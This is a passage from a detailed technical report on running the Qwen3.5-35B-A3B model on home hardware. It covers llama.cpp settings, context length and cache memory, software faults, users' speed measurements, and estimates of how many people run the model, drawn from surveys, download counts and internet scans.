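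If the user doesn't set a context length, llama-server starts from the one recorded in the model file, 262,144 tokens. It may then shorten the window to as little as 4,096 tokens to keep about 1 GB of VRAM free. Setting the context length and the number of GPU layers by hand should prevent this, but the launch will fail if the model doesn't fit.

The three YaRN options on the fifth line stretch the native window by a factor of 4. Unsloth mentions that YaRN can extend the window to a million tokens, but none of the commands in its guide turns it on. Some versions of llama-server may also cap each conversation at the length recorded in the model file. The start-up log shows the window in use, and `--override-kv` can change the recorded length. If it is changed, YaRN's original length must stay set to 262,144, because it otherwise defaults to the recorded length.

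**The cache precision.** The table shows how the window, the YaRN factor and the cache format work together with the 22.2 GB file.

| Window | YaRN factor | Cache format | Cache size | Left on the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262,144 | none | 16-bit | 5.4 GB | 6.8 GB |
| 524,288 | 2 | 8-bit | 5.7 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 1,010,000 | 4 | 8-bit keys, 4-bit values | 8.4 GB | 3.8 GB |
| 1,010,000 | 4 | 4-bit | 5.8 GB | 6.3 GB |

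Each doubling of the window roughly halves the cache's precision and adds more YaRN scaling, so it makes sense to choose the shortest window that holds the document. The mixed format in the third row is a possible compromise, since keys need more bits than values when each token has its own scale, as in llama.cpp. Some builds may need an extra compilation option to run mixed formats quickly.

With `--parallel 1`, llama-server has one slot, which holds one conversation at a time, so a second request has to wait. More slots would need more DeltaNet states and might have to divide the context window between them. When another conversation takes over the slot, llama-server can move the idle one to main memory, up to 8.6 GB by default. A full 4-bit cache fits within that limit, but a full 8-bit cache takes 11 GB, so the user would have to raise the limit or let the model process the document again.

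By default, llama-server accepts connections only from the same computer, on port 8080, and requires no password. Anyone who opens it to a network should set a key with `--api-key`. The server's default time limit is an hour, well above the 7.5 to 15 minutes estimated for reading a million tokens, but the program sending the request may time out sooner.

llama.cpp changes quickly, so older instructions can fail. Unsloth's guide explains how to turn thinking off by passing a setting to the chat template, and the August manual also lists a `--reasoning off` option. Newer installations can start the server with `llama serve`, as shown on Unsloth's *Qwen3.5-9B-GGUF* page.

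### Keeping the experts in main memory

Graphics cards with less memory can run the model if some of the experts stay in the computer's main memory. In llama.cpp, `--cpu-moe` keeps all the experts there, and `--n-cpu-moe N` keeps only those from N layers there. The attention and DeltaNet parts stay on the card with the cache.

The experts make up about 19 GB of the 4-bit file, or nearly 0.5 GB per layer. With a million-token 4-bit cache, the weights and cache come to 28 GB, about 2.2 GB more than a card sold as 24 GB can hold. If buffers take another 2 GB, moving the experts of nine layers to main memory would free enough space. With all the experts in main memory, the card needs roughly 3 GB for weights and 5.8 GB for the cache, so even a 12 GB card could in theory hold the full window.

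The slowdown is bearable because each token uses so few experts that the processor reads only about 0.6 GB of their weights. Ordinary dual-channel desktop memory delivers about 90 GB per second, so this takes roughly 7 milliseconds. If a dense model had 10 GB of its weights in main memory, the processor would have to read all 10 GB for every token, which would take over a tenth of a second.

The processor also does the experts' arithmetic during decoding, so the weights don't have to cross the slower connection to the card. Only the token's 2,048 numbers per layer go back and forth. Unsloth applies the same method to the 397B model and reports more than 25 tokens per second with one 24 GB card and 256 GB of main memory.

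Prefill gains much less from the design because a batch of tokens uses nearly all the experts. By default, llama.cpp runs large calculations on the card, so it must copy the experts there for each batch. At the standard 512 tokens per batch, a million-token prompt needs nearly 2,000 batches. Copying 19 GB for each one would take about ten minutes in total at 63 GB per second, before any arithmetic. Batches of 4,096 tokens would cut the copying time to a little over a minute, but they need larger buffers on the card. To use them, the user has to raise both `--batch-size` and `--ubatch-size`.

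### Ollama and the separate vision file

GGUF suppliers put the part of Qwen3.5 that processes images in a separate "mmproj" file. Unsloth warned that because of these separate files, no Qwen3.5 GGUF worked in Ollama, and it recommended other programs based on llama.cpp. The warning concerned downloaded GGUF files, but Ollama also distributes its own copies. Its *qwen3.5:0.8b* page lists a 35B version in the same family, with support for images, tools and thinking.

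PenguinPulse's *Ollama v0.17.5 Adds Qwen 3.5 Models* (2026) reported on 5 March that version 0.17.5 had fixed several faults. Qwen3.5 models had crashed when Ollama split them between the GPU and the CPU, as owners of GPUs with little memory needed to do. The models had also repeated themselves because Ollama's copies lacked the penalty on repeated tokens, and some users had to download them again.

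The same version let Ollama run imported Qwen3.5 GGUF files properly. Unsloth's guide still had its warning after 17 March, perhaps because the fix covered the text file but not the separate vision file, or because Unsloth had not updated the warning.

### Tool calls and the chat template

When an agent offers the model a tool, such as a command that reads a file, the chat template describes the tool in the prompt. The model requests the tool in a fixed format, the agent runs it, and the template adds the result to the next prompt. A mistake in the template can therefore break tool use even if the model's weights have no faults.

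Qwen3.5's template had such a mistake. Unsloth's model card dates the repair to 27 February, three days after the release. On 5 March Unsloth told users to download its files again and said the template fix applied to every format and every supplier. Suppliers normally copy the original template into their files, so switching suppliers wouldn't have helped. Users of llama.cpp could avoid the 22 GB download by loading a corrected template with `--chat-template-file`. This fault was separate from the MXFP4 problem in Unsloth's first 4-bit file.

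Volunteers were still revising chat templates for Qwen models in May. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* (2026) records that version 16, of 14 May, returned to Qwen's native tool-call format. The next version fixed a fault that made the model end its turn when it tried to write to the user and call a tool at the same time. It also removed extra line breaks around the model's reasoning and tool calls, which had made the next prompt differ from the cached tokens and forced the program to process the prompt again.

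### Reading the whole prompt again

A program can't undo updates to Qwen3.5's DeltaNet states, so it needs a saved copy of them, called a checkpoint, to avoid re-reading an edited prompt from the start. At the release, llama.cpp saved a checkpoint only after it had read the entire prompt. On 28 February, aagit (2026) measured the effect on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in a code contribution to llama.cpp's *server*. The test sent a prompt of about 50,000 tokens, then the same prompt with the last tenth removed. The first took 43.1 seconds to process and the second took 37.5 seconds, although it contained no new text. With a checkpoint after every batch, the second took 0.9 seconds. Devstral, a model without DeltaNet layers, took 0.1 seconds without the change.

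Two people confirmed that the new code stopped the re-reading for them, one while using the coding agent OpenCode. aagit withdrew the contribution on 21 March because llama.cpp had added options that did the same thing. Without those options, the program still had to read about 6,000 extra tokens after each cut.

A smaller fault made the program re-read about 512 tokens at every turn, even in conversations without edits. On 10 March llama.cpp's maintainer merged a fix, *server : make 2 checkpoints near the end of the prompt* (ggerganov, 2026). The program now saves two checkpoints, one about 512 tokens before the end of the prompt and one four tokens before the end. The second leaves out the last four tokens because they may include the marker that opens the model's reasoning. The template removes that reasoning from the next prompt, so a checkpoint that included the marker would be useless.

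Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code made the problem worse. The Japanese note *Claude Codeにおけるllama.cppのQwen3.5 KVキャッシュ無効化問題のメモ* (24 March 2026) describes delays of two to three minutes per request. Claude Code put a line that kept changing near the start of its instructions, which ran to more than 24,000 tokens, so llama.cpp treated each request as a new prompt and reprocessed all of it. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_ATTRIBUTION_HEADER` to 0 in Claude Code's settings removes the line, and several users confirmed that this helped.

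According to the same note, the server programs had similar trouble. In vLLM, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reused almost none of its earlier computation, compared with about 20% for the older Qwen3-30B-A3B. SGLang could reuse some with a non-default setting. vLLM's instructions for the model still list this reuse as experimental.

On 30 April BlisteringViola listed ten related reports in another contribution to *server* and argued that llama.cpp restored a checkpoint and then immediately erased it, which made checkpoints useless for hybrid models. It is doubtful that llama.cpp always did this, since users had seen checkpoints work in March. With the proposed change, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reused 73% of the prompt by the fifth turn of a short conversation. llama.cpp's automated checker flagged the contribution as AI-generated, and the project closed it without merging it.

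The August manual describes up to 32 checkpoints per slot, at least 8,192 tokens apart. At the minimum spacing, they cover 262,144 tokens, which is the model's native window. To cover a million tokens, the user can space the checkpoints more widely, as in the command above, or keep about 124, which would take 7.8 GB of main memory. With the wider spacing, the program may have to re-read up to 32,768 unchanged tokens after an edit before it reaches the edited part.

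DeltaNet states also caused trouble in other software. Speculative decoding speeds up generation by guessing several tokens and discarding the wrong ones, but a wrong guess can't be removed from a DeltaNet state. eauchs's *fix* for this in Qwen3.5's mixture-of-experts models was also closed. For people who use llama.cpp from Python, avion23's *fix* (2026), merged on 1 June, makes the program read the whole prompt again if the user edits the history, which is slow but gives the model the right state.

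### Coding agents and other clients

Many of these reports came from people running coding agents, which resend a long and growing prompt at every step. Ollama Explorer lists one-line commands that start Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode or the general-purpose agent OpenClaw with the 35B model. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* also mentions Pi.dev and explains how to keep the model's reasoning out of its visible answer, where it can interrupt a tool call.

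People also used the model without a large context window. In *Qwen 3.5 Local*, a Mac user describes the 4-bit 35B-A3B as the everyday choice for coding, debugging and tool use, and keeps the slower 27B for the hardest problems. By version 0.24, Ollama's release notes suggested Qwen3.6 instead for local use with the Codex app (*Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*).

llama-server can also act as an agent by itself. Its experimental tools let the model read and edit files and run commands on the user's computer. They are off by default, and the manual warns against enabling them in untrusted environments. It also offers a way to run them inside a container, separate from the rest of the system.

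Unsloth's guide includes sample code for similar tools. Its command tool blocks any command containing the letters "rm", "sudo", "dd" or "chmod". This stops some dangerous commands, but also the harmless `git add`, because "add" contains "dd". The Python tool runs whatever code the model writes without checking it.

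## Users' measurements: memory and speed on their own machines

Home users began posting speeds for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B within days of its release. Their reports cover far more kinds of hardware than the controlled tests, but many omit details needed to interpret them. The longest measurements of this model on a 32 GB card stop at about 262,000 tokens, a quarter of the window Alibaba claims. The only known report of a filled million-token window is a second-hand account of a run on a 24 GB card.

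### How to read a speed report

A useful report gives the model version, since Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 are easy to confuse, and the quantized file, since a 6-bit file is over 10 GB larger than a 3-bit one. It also gives the precision of the KV cache, the context window set at launch, the number of tokens actually in the prompt, and separate speeds for prefill and decoding. Many posts give a window and one speed but not the prompt length.

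llama.cpp reserves the whole cache at launch, so a test with a short prompt is enough to show that the cache fits. But the speeds measured in that test apply only to short prompts, and the program can still run out of memory on a long one. Jannasch, in *Qwen 3.6 35B on RTX 5060 Ti*, reports such a failure on a 16 GB card with a cache of about 3.5 bits per number. With a 450,000-token window, llama.cpp started with 414 MB to spare but ran out of memory on a large prompt. With a 400,000-token window, it completed every test, but the longest prompt was only about 108,000 tokens.

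A long session isn't evidence of a long context. Jannasch kept coding sessions going for more than four hours with an option that drops the oldest tokens when the window fills up, so the model no longer had the start of the conversation.

Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. *I Tried to Run Qwen at 160K Context on a 16GB GPU*, an earlier post by Jannasch about the same card, lists a 90,000-token prompt that took 92.7 seconds at 1,123 tokens per second. At that speed, the model would read about 104,000 tokens in 92.7 seconds. The post also gives the same time, 64.8 seconds, for the 35B-A3B and the dense Qwen3.5-9B to read 75,000 tokens. The 9B uses three times as many parameters per token, so an exact tie is unlikely, and one of the figures may be a copying mistake.

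Single readings can also be far off. *Verifying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on RTX 5090* (2026) describes a first result of 18 tokens per second for Qwen3.6, about one-twelfth of the 214 that Qwen3.5 had reached on the same card. The writer later traced the low reading to an unexpected cause.

### Memory use compared with the calculation

The website Hardware Corner measured VRAM use in llama.cpp at ten context lengths. The table gives some of its results for 4-bit files, in GB.

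| Context length | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 19 | 16 |
| 32K | 20 | 18 |
| 65K | 20 | 20 |
| 131K | 22 | 24 |
| 262K | 25 | 33 |

Between the shortest and longest contexts, memory use rises by 6 GB for the 35B-A3B and 17 GB for the 27B. The calculated 16-bit caches grow by 5.3 GB and 16.9 GB. Hardware Corner reports whole gigabytes, so the measurements agree with the calculation to within rounding. The 27B uses 3 GB less memory at the shortest context, but its larger cache eliminates that difference by 65K tokens.

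Jannasch's log allows a more precise check. With a window of 163,840 tokens and a 4-bit cache, llama.cpp reserved 1,009 MB. The calculation gives 1,007 MB, of which 944 MB is for the keys and values and 63 MB is for the DeltaNet states. The cache grows in proportion to the window, so this match is good evidence that a 4-bit cache for 1,010,000 tokens would take about 5.8 GB.

Another measurement is harder to use because the cache precision is unknown. wal.sh's *Qwen3.6 and the KV Cache Constraint* reports a user's finding that increasing the context from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens took about 800 MB more VRAM. The calculated increase is 1,258 MB at 16 bits and 668 MB at 8.5 bits. An 8-bit cache with slightly larger working buffers would explain the measurement, but that is a guess.

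Other programs need more memory than llama.cpp. oMLX, which runs models on Macs, collects its users' benchmarks. On a 64 GB M1 Ultra, oMLX's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-oQ4e* lists peak memory of 20.4 GB with 1K tokens and 30.7 GB with 195K. The 10.3 GB increase is about two and a half times the calculated size of a 16-bit cache. Another oMLX page shows almost the same increase on an M4 Pro, so the software is probably responsible. If memory use kept rising at that rate, a million tokens would need over 70 GB, although the weights and a 16-bit cache should take only about 41 GB.

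vLLM also left room for much less text on a 32 GB RTX 5090. In Joshua8 AI's *Running Qwen3.5-35B on an RTX 5090 with vLLM* (2026), the server accepted requests of up to 128K tokens, but its cache could hold only about 92K. The weights took 22 GB and the cache used 8 bits per number. By calculation, 92K tokens need less than 1 GB at that precision, so most of the remaining memory went to other things.

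One of these was a speed test built into vLLM's DeltaNet code. On the first request, the code tries several versions of each calculation to find the fastest, which temporarily takes 4 to 8 GB of memory. vLLM had already reserved most of the card's memory, so the server crashed on its first request after starting normally. Joshua8 AI got around this by running the speed test on a 96 GB card, which most owners of a gaming card don't have access to, and reusing the saved results on the RTX 5090.

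### How speed changes as the text gets longer

Hardware Corner also measured the speed of the 4-bit 35B-A3B in tokens per second. The RTX 3090 is an older card with 24 GB of memory.

| Context length | RTX 5090, prefill | RTX 5090, decoding | RTX 3090, prefill | RTX 3090, decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 6,605 | 165 | 2,622 | 111 |
| 32K | 5,611 | 143 | 2,121 | 101 |
| 65K | 4,624 | 134 | 1,749 | 93 |
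| 131K | 3,242 | 118 | 1,288 | 79 |
| 262K | 2,003 | 97 | – | – |

Hardware Corner estimates the wait before an answer by dividing the context length by the prefill speed, which gives 131 seconds for 262K tokens on the RTX 5090. This estimate is correct only if the speed is an average over the whole prompt. The test program, llama-bench, can also measure how fast the model processes new tokens when the cache already holds a given number of them. If the speed was measured that way, the actual wait is shorter, because the model processed the earlier tokens faster.

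A separate run suggests that the speeds in the table are speeds at the end of a text, not averages over the whole text. Hardware Corner gave the RTX 3090 a prompt of 260K tokens through llama.cpp's server, using an automatic setting to fit the model on the card. The server averaged 1,045 tokens per second and read the prompt in about 249 seconds. If the table's speeds were averages, their trend would give about 309 seconds, longer than the run took, even with all the weights on the card. If they are speeds at the end of a text, the trend gives about 201 seconds, and the tight fit could explain the extra time. In that case, the RTX 5090 would need about 81 seconds for 262K tokens instead of 131. The H200 took 14.8 seconds for a prompt of about that length.

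Decoding slowed less. At 262K tokens, the RTX 5090 took 4.2 milliseconds longer per token than at 4K, and the calculated cache was 5.3 GB larger. That works out to reading the extra cache at about 1,250 GB per second, or 70% of the card's rated memory speed. Dürrmeier and Lerner measured only 21% for another model in different software, so llama.cpp with a 16-bit cache seems to avoid that problem.

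A compressed cache can be slower to use, even though it contains less data to read. In Jannasch's Qwen3.6 tests with a 4-bit cache, decoding fell from 89 tokens per second after a 7,500-token prompt to 46 after 108,000 tokens. The longer prompt added 10.5 milliseconds to the time needed to generate each token. At the RTX 5060 Ti's rated 448 GB per second, reading uncompressed cache data for the additional text would take less than 5 milliseconds. The card evidently spent most of the extra time unpacking the cached values and calculating with them. With the 3.5-bit TurboQuant format, decoding fell further, from 74 to 21 tokens per second.

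If the slowdown with a 4-bit cache continued at the same rate, this card would run at about nine tokens per second with a million tokens of context, assuming they fit in memory. An RTX 5090 should be faster, but its speed with a 16-bit cache doesn't reliably predict its speed with a 4-bit cache.

Jannasch also tried 5-bit keys with 4-bit values, and prefill fell from 1,585 to 113 tokens per second. At that speed, a million tokens would take two and a half hours. Jannasch suspects that llama.cpp had switched to a slower method for this combination. The build may have lacked the compilation option that some mixed formats need. Because 8-bit keys with 4-bit values are also a mixed format, it is worth timing a short prompt before using them.

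### Reports from individual machines

The next table lists reports about Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on other machines. One row comes from Jannasch and one from AI-RADAR's *Qwen 3.5 35B MoE*, which summarises another user's test. The Ultra and Pro rows are from oMLX, and the rest are from users' posts online. A dash means the report doesn't include the figure.

| Machine | Weights | Window set | Tokens read | Prefill, tokens per second | Decoding, tokens per second |
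|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB (AI-RADAR) | 4-bit, partly in main memory | 131,072 | 99,961 | 1,154 | 44 |
| RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB (Jannasch) | 3-bit | 163,840 | about 75,000 | 1,168 | 47–51 |
| RTX 5080, 16 GB | 4-bit | 200K | – | – | 63 |
| RTX 5080, 16 GB | 3-bit | 122,880 | – | about 500 | about 120 |
| Two RTX 4090s, 48 GB in total | 8-bit | 256K | – | – | 110 |
| M1 Ultra, 64 GB | 4-bit | 200,000 | 195K | 793 | 31 |
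| M4 Pro, 64 GB | – | 131,072 | 128K | 303 | 17 |
| M3 MacBook Air, 24 GB | – | – | – | – | 14–22 |

The two RTX 5060 Ti machines processed input text at nearly the same speed, although the one in AI-RADAR's summary kept the experts of 24 layers in main memory. It used batches of 2,048 tokens, while Jannasch's card was nearly full and had room for batches of only 256. The larger batches probably made up for the slower memory.

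The first RTX 5080 report gives a 200K context window but not how much text was in it. The 4-bit file is larger than the card's 16 GB, so some of the weights must have been in main memory. The reported speed of 63 tokens per second shows that this split works well, but it doesn't establish how fast the setup is with long prompts.

The other RTX 5080 owner used 15.4 GB of VRAM with the window of 122,880 tokens. With a window of 155,904 tokens, the model wrote 125 tokens per second, but with a window 256 tokens larger, it wrote only 9. A likely cause is that the card ran out of VRAM and the driver began using main memory instead. The owner also got 9 tokens per second with four conversation slots, which take more memory too. The owner blamed the model's design and expected the same limit on other cards, but Jannasch ran a larger window on a 16 GB card without the slowdown.

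On the MacBook Air, the dense 27B generated 2 tokens per second, so the 35B-A3B was 7 to 11 times as fast. That is roughly the expected difference, since the 27B uses nine times as many active parameters for each token.

Macs with more memory can hold long texts but may take a long time to process them. The M4 Pro took 432 seconds to process 128K tokens and about 15 minutes for 195K. Its decoding speed fell from 74 tokens per second with 1K tokens in context to 9 with 195K. The M1 Ultra processed 195K tokens in 252 seconds. Its prefill speed unexpectedly jumped from 852 tokens per second at 8K to 2,238 at 16K, while its decoding speed fell from 53 to 37. The software or its settings probably changed between those two measurements.

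Hardware Corner also lists results for AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, a chip with unified memory, including 27 tokens per second at 131K context with 8-bit weights. These results are less trustworthy than its other figures because the page ends with a sentence, apparently left by an AI assistant, in which the assistant says it wrote the section "based on the diagrams provided".

The smallest graphics card in these reports is a 4 GB GTX 1650. *Nineteen gigabytes of my 3090 sat empty. The 3060 kept up* (Bartlett, September 2026) reports that this card ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 20 tokens per second with the experts of 38 of the 40 layers in main memory. A 12 GB RTX 3060 reached 28 tokens per second with the same setting and 39 after tuning.

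The 4-bit weights alone take about 22 GB, so an 8 GB card can't run the model with a 262K window without using main memory, although some users have understood that it can. With all the experts in main memory, the rest of the model needs roughly 3 GB on the card and a 4-bit cache for the native window needs 1.5 GB, so an 8 GB card could hold both. One owner of an 8 GB RTX 3050 found the 35B-A3B responsive and useful for coding, and must have been running it in a similar way.

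The newest model also needs to be split, with part of it kept off the graphics card. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* measured 127 tokens per second on an RTX 3090 and 34 on a 12 GB RTX 3060. Forcing the model's table of short word sequences onto the RTX 3090 made the model 60 times slower.

These results come from people who chose to publish them, and someone whose model crashed or ran slowly has less reason to post. Someone who tried ten configurations will usually report the best. One credible report is enough to establish that a set-up can work, but even many such reports don't establish how often it works or what speed a typical owner gets. Speeds differ even among successful reports on the same card. For short prompts on the RTX 5090, Hardware Corner measured 165 tokens per second, Joshua8 AI measured 202, and the writer who later tested Qwen3.6 measured 214.

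Users' impressions of answer quality are weaker evidence still. Ding (2026), in *JET*, gave a 4-bit Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the same 14,042 short exam questions twice on an RTX 4090, once through CUDA and once through Vulkan, two software interfaces to the card. The model scored 82.57% with CUDA and 82.62% with Vulkan, but 328 answers changed. A user who tries a handful of prompts could easily mistake such changes for a real difference in quality.

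### Windows of 450,000 and a million tokens

*Running Qwen 35B MoE at 450k Context on a Single 32GB GPU* describes a setup for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with a 450,000-token window on an RTX 5090. The 6-bit weights take 28.5 GB. The TurboQuant cache, at about 3.5 bits, should need 2.0 GB by calculation, but the guide allows 2.7 GB. The only reported test is a one-sentence request for a web page with a 3D video game character. The model wrote a working page, but the window was almost empty when it started.

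According to the guide, the set-up leaves almost no spare memory, and accuracy drops beyond the native window. It recommends shorter contexts for important work. Jannasch's 450,000-token window failed on a large prompt, so this set-up might fail too. A 4-bit file would free several gigabytes and make a full window more likely to work.

*Running 1M Context Window on 24GB VRAM Using KVarN Quantization*, an unsigned summary from Daily News, describes a user who filled the window while running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on a 24 GB RTX 3090, with 17 GB of weights and a 4-bit cache. The user hid seven pieces of information in a million-token text, and the model found all of them.

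The cache used KVarN, a method from Huawei. According to *KVarN* (2026), the program first rotates the keys and values, much as TurboQuant does. It then rescales the numbers so that all tokens have a similar spread, and so do all channels. Rescaling the tokens changes the spread of the channels, and vice versa, so the program alternates between them several times. Finally, it rounds the numbers and stores one set of scales for the tokens and another for the channels. Undoing the extra scaling takes only one more operation per number. *Serving Qwen3.5-397B-A17B at 1M Tokens on 2× DGX Spark* used the same method for its 900,000-token speed test.

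The Daily News account is plausible. At 4 bits, a million-token cache takes a little over 5 GB. With 17 GB of weights, the total is about 22 to 23 GB, which fits on a card sold as 24 GB because it holds 25.8 GB. The user ran BeeLlama.cpp, a modified version of llama.cpp. Its release notes, *github Anbeeld/beellama.cpp v0.4.0*, list KVarN formats from 2 to 8 bits and support for Qwen3.6, which has the same layers as Qwen3.5.

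But the summary's claim that the cache works "without losing retrieval accuracy" is too strong, because the summary describes only one test, with seven facts and no comparison with an uncompressed cache. If the model had an 87% chance of finding each fact, it would still find all seven more than a third of the time. The test also didn't require the model to combine facts, which was much harder for the uncompressed model at this length. The summary gives no reading time, but Hardware Corner's speeds for the same card suggest about half an hour.

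No one seems to have published reading times or answer quality for a comparable run on a 32 GB card, but Hardware Corner's RTX 5090 results allow an estimate of the time. The card took 0.31 milliseconds to read one more token at 131K and 0.50 milliseconds at 262K. If the time per token keeps rising at that rate, it reaches about 1.6 milliseconds at 1,010,000 tokens. The whole prompt would then take about 14 minutes if the published speeds are for reading at each length, or about 27 minutes if they are averages over the whole prompt. Those speeds probably came from a 16-bit cache, which wouldn't fit at this length, and the necessary 4-bit cache could make the wait longer.

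## Surveys and counts: who can run such models and what outsiders can see

Few people own a graphics card with 32 GB of memory, the kind Alibaba's claim refers to, and by the start of September 2026 a new one cost over $5,000. Many more could run Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a shorter context window or with part of the model in main memory, but nobody knows how many do. Outsiders can count graphics cards, downloads and servers left open to the internet, but each count misses many users, and none shows what people use the model for.

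### Graphics cards in the Steam survey

Valve, which runs the online games store Steam, publishes monthly statistics on its users' computers. The table compares the share of surveyed machines with each amount of VRAM in July and November. The July figures come from tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey*, and the November figures come from HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026).

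| VRAM | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 25.32% | 35.01% |
| 12 GB | 12.88% | 20.81% |
| 16 GB | 25.90% | 17.07% |
| 24 GB | 5.43% | 2.32% |

It is hard to believe that more than half of the 24 GB cards disappeared in four months. Judd (2026) writes in *Steam Hardware Survey* that November's swings in VRAM "look more like a sampling error or detection change". Chance alone is an unlikely cause, because the 16 GB share fell by almost nine points. The number of users polled is not public, as KitGuru's *RX 9070 XT and RX 9060 XT GPUs make gains* points out, but even with only 10,000 machines a month, chance would rarely move that share by much more than one point.

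So either different people took part in the survey or Steam measured memory differently, and both have happened this year. *GeForce RTX 3060 Surges Past RTX 5070 In Wild Steam Survey Reversal* (Lilly, 2026) attributes a reversal in October to changes in which regions took part. *Valve says it misreported VRAM capacity on some graphics cards* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Valve admitted the error in February.

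July's figure for 16 GB is probably too high. HotHardware suspects that it includes many integrated graphics chips, which have no memory of their own and borrow the computer's. The shares of individual cards support this. Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* gives July shares for four popular cards that come with 16 GB, totaling 7.9%. That total overstates the share of these cards with 16 GB, because two of the four also come in 8 GB versions. The survey also included a growing group of machines with 64 GB, more than any gaming card has.

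For 32 GB, the best guide is the share of the RTX 5090. TechSpot's *Steam survey's top graphics card changes again* reports that the card entered the main chart in June 2025 at 0.19% of machines surveyed. The share has probably grown since, but the July figures set a rough ceiling of 7.2% for 32 GB. In that month 51.42% of machines had at least 10 GB, and the 12, 16 and 24 GB groups made up 44.2 points of this. The remainder covers all other sizes from 10 GB up, including 32 GB.

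### The price of a 32 GB card

The RTX 5090 was meant to sell for about $2,000. Club386's *Regular Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 cards sail beyond $5,090* found that the cheapest one had reached $5,169 in the United States, £3,939 in Britain and €4,857 in the EU.

In August, Windows Central found an HP desktop with an RTX 5090 on sale for $4,389.99, which was $410 less than the cheapest RTX 5090 sold on its own at Newegg. The desktop came with only 16 GB of main memory. That is enough when the weights and cache are on the card, but it leaves little room for the idle conversations and checkpoints that llama-server keeps in main memory.

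### Who could run it with less

Counting only owners of 32 GB cards understates how many people can run the model at all. With the experts in main memory, an 8 GB card could hold the native window, and a 12 GB card could, in theory, hold a million tokens. The four groups in the table made up 75% of the machines surveyed in November.

Main memory rules out many of them. The experts take up about 19 GB, so a machine with an 8 GB card needs 32 GB of main memory or more. HardverFokusz.hu reports that 41.39% of the machines had 16 GB and 37.38% had 32 GB. The published shares don't show how many machines have both a suitable card and enough main memory, and multiplying the two percentages would be wrong because people who buy better cards tend to buy more memory too.

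The survey also leaves out everyone except Steam users who agree to submit their data when asked, according to Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5060 and 5070 suddenly boom in popularity*. Windows machines made up 93.57% of the November survey and Linux machines 4.2%, so only about 2% were Macs. A Mac with 32 GB or more of unified memory can hold the 4-bit model, but many Mac owners have no reason to install Steam. Companies and universities don't put Steam on their servers or most of their workstations either, and one of those machines can serve a whole department.

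Some errors go the other way. According to TechSpot, one entry in the chart mostly represents people who play on rented cloud computers, where they can't simply install a language model. When a machine has several graphics adapters, Valve now records only the one with the most memory. The owner of two RTX 4090s who ran this model with 8-bit weights has 48 GB but would appear in the survey as having 24 GB.

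### Download counts

By 8 June 2026, LM Studio's page for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B showed 790,300 downloads. That is an average of about 7,600 a day since the release.

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, counts downloads separately for each compressed copy and displays only the last month's figure. Intel's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-int4-AutoRound*, a 4-bit version, had 8,771 downloads in the month before 1 June. AesSedai's GGUF files had 498 in the month before 22 August, although one of them was the most accurate 4-bit file in Unsloth's comparison. According to Intel's page, the model has 259 quantized versions. To get a total, a researcher would have to add up the downloads of all of these and the original every month, and still wouldn't know how many people had downloaded them.

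One person can account for several downloads. Unsloth replaced its files twice within ten days of the release, so someone who started on the first day and kept up to date would have downloaded the main 4-bit file three times. Others download the 3-, 4- and 5-bit files to compare them. A company may also rebuild its test servers every night and automatically download the model each time. Many people download a model, find it too slow, and never use it again.

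Other users never appear in the count. Ollama and other sites distribute their own copies. The copy on the Chinese site GitCode has a separate counter, which stood at zero. A user can also move a 22 GB file to another computer on a portable drive. A single download can serve many people. DeepInfra sells access to an 8-bit copy with the native context window, and all its customers share the files the company downloaded. But because the model is hosted, DeepInfra can observe their requests.

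Because there are errors in both directions, the number of users could be higher or lower than 790,300. The figure still suggests that interest went well beyond a few enthusiasts. Counts from one site are more useful for tracking changes over time, such as how quickly people moved from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.6.

Usage counters have similar gaps. In June, a statistics page for the 35B-A3B from the coding agent OpenCode showed no use in its current two-month window. Some people probably did use the two together, since Ollama Explorer lists a one-line command for doing so. The counter probably covers only requests that pass through OpenCode's own service, which excludes requests to a model on the same computer.

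### Servers open to the internet

Some local models are visible from outside because their owners have connected them to the internet without protection. To find them, a scanner sends a short request to many internet addresses and records which ones answer the way a particular program does. Ollama is easy to identify this way. By default it requires no password, and it will send a list of its installed models to anyone who can reach it.

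The largest such study is *Silent Brothers*. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, published it in January 2026 with Censys, a commercial internet-scanning company. It recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,000 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. A core of 23,000 hosts, or 13%, accounted for most of the activity. Nearly half of all the hosts were set up for tool calling, but many models support tools as standard, so this doesn't mean that half of the hosts were running agents.

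The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported that a little over 30% of the exposed hosts were in China, which would be about 53,000. The United States, Germany, France, South Korea and India also had large numbers. The hosts were on both home and cloud networks, so some were rented servers rather than personal computers.

The total of 175,000 covers the whole period, and fewer hosts would have been online on any one day. If the researchers told hosts apart by internet address, they may also have counted some machines more than once, because many home connections change address.

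None of these hosts could have been running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which came out the following month. A new scan could look for the model by name, but it would miss copies that users had renamed.

But most home users would not appear in a new scan either. Ollama and llama-server accept connections only from the same computer by default, and even if the user changes that, home routers and company firewalls normally block requests from outside. A scan for Ollama also misses people who use llama.cpp, LM Studio or MLX. Going by LM Studio's download figures, even if each user had downloaded the 35B-A3B three times, about 260,000 people would have downloaded it there within four months of its release. That is more than all the Ollama hosts, with any model, that the scan found in nearly ten months.

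Exposed hosts are not a representative sample of all hosts. Their owners either chose to open them or made a mistake, and people who take more care with security may well use their models differently. The scan is better evidence about security. A regulator could use such a scan to find unprotected servers and warn the network operators without knowing how many other hosts exist.

### Asking the users

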